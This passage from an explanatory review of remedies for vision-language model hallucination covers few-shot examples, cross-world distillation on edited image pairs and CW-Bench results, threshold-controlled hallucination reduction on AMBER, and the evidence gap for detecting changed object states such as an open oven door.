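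Examples can't give a model an ability it lacks. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. For images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no particular count is typical, examples gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. Using 16 or 32 examples with images can also take up more than 100,000 tokens.

### Training on edited images

Cross-world distillation trains a model on pairs of original and edited images. Sun and colleagues, who created CW-Bench, used 2,365 such pairs with multiple-choice questions. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's answer probabilities. Here the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a short hint about the answer.

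The student writes an answer for the original image. The program then computes both models' probabilities for each word of that answer, first with the original image and then with the edited one. The training adds up three mismatches between student and teacher:

loss = mismatch on the original + mismatch on the edited image + λ × mismatch in the change between them

The change is log p(original) − log p(edited), computed for every vocabulary entry, and λ sets the weight of the third part. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the student's margins for "closed" are 3 for the closed oven and 1 for the open one, while the teacher's are 2 and −2. The student's margin changes by 2 and the teacher's by 4, so training pushes the student to respond more strongly to the door. A general habit of saying yes would raise both of the student's margins equally and leave the change at 2, so the third part targets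 sensitivity rather than the criterion.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on 594 test pairs:

| Training | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 79.5% | 47.6% |
| Hinted teacher, originals only | 74.8% | 80.0% | 60.6% |
| Both images, without the third part | 72.7% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Both images, with the third part | 78.1% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

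The student's accuracy rose on both halves of the test. Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation with the hinted teacher. Adding the edited images alone slightly lowered the pair score, and adding the comparison between images then raised it by 6.7 points. With a separate, larger teacher and no hint, the full method reached only 55.4%, still above the 49.5% for standard distillation.

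The trained model's pair score on questions about things the edit had not touched also rose, from 59.9% to 73.6%, so it hadn't simply learned to change its answer whenever an image looked different. On seven other benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, though distillation on originals alone reached 79.8%. The small student beat much larger models on CW-Bench, but its training pairs came from the same editor and procedure as the test pairs. A test with another editor would show how much of that lead remains.

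Some training methods have a setting that determines how cautious the model is. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct answers and 2.9 million deliberately wrong ones, using markers to label phrases as reliable or doubtful. When the probability of a doubtful marker exceeds a threshold, the model goes back and rewrites the phrase. The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B's image descriptions on the AMBER benchmark. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that a description mentions, so it plays a role similar to the hit rate.

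| Version | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Trained, mild threshold | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Trained, strict threshold | 10.2% | 26.9% |

The mild threshold reduced hallucinations somewhat without reducing coverage. The strict threshold reduced hallucinations far more, but much of that reduction came from mentioning about half as many of the objects present in the image.

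### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers has no consistent effect. It helped slightly on CounterCount's altered images but lowered accuracy on BEAF's removed objects and PVFH-Bench's absent look-alikes.

A separate request to look again seems more promising. In the experiment that swapped the image halfway through, it restored most of the accuracy that the largest "Thinking" model had lost. However, the first image always led to the wrong answer in that test, and a request that is useful in practice must also leave correct answers unchanged. It might not, because a model might treat any repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Asking again about both the closed and the open oven would test this.

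### Remedies for wrong states

None of these studies compares a remedy's hit rate and false-yes rate on missing objects with its rates on wrong states. The critiques of contrastive decoding rely mainly on POPE, which asks only whether objects are present. The faucet experiment tests state but includes no missing objects. Wang and colleagues' worked examples cover color, shape, number and position, but not whether something is open, full or finished. CW-Bench includes added and removed objects and changes of posture, such as from lying to standing, but its results combine all types of edit.

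PriVE-Bench comes closest to a comparison. Showing models both images helped on average with changed numbers, logos, object features and brain scans, but made it harder for them to notice that an expected part was missing. A remedy that works for one kind of change can therefore fail for another, and a good result on missing objects is weak evidence that a model will notice a changed object feature, such as an open oven door.
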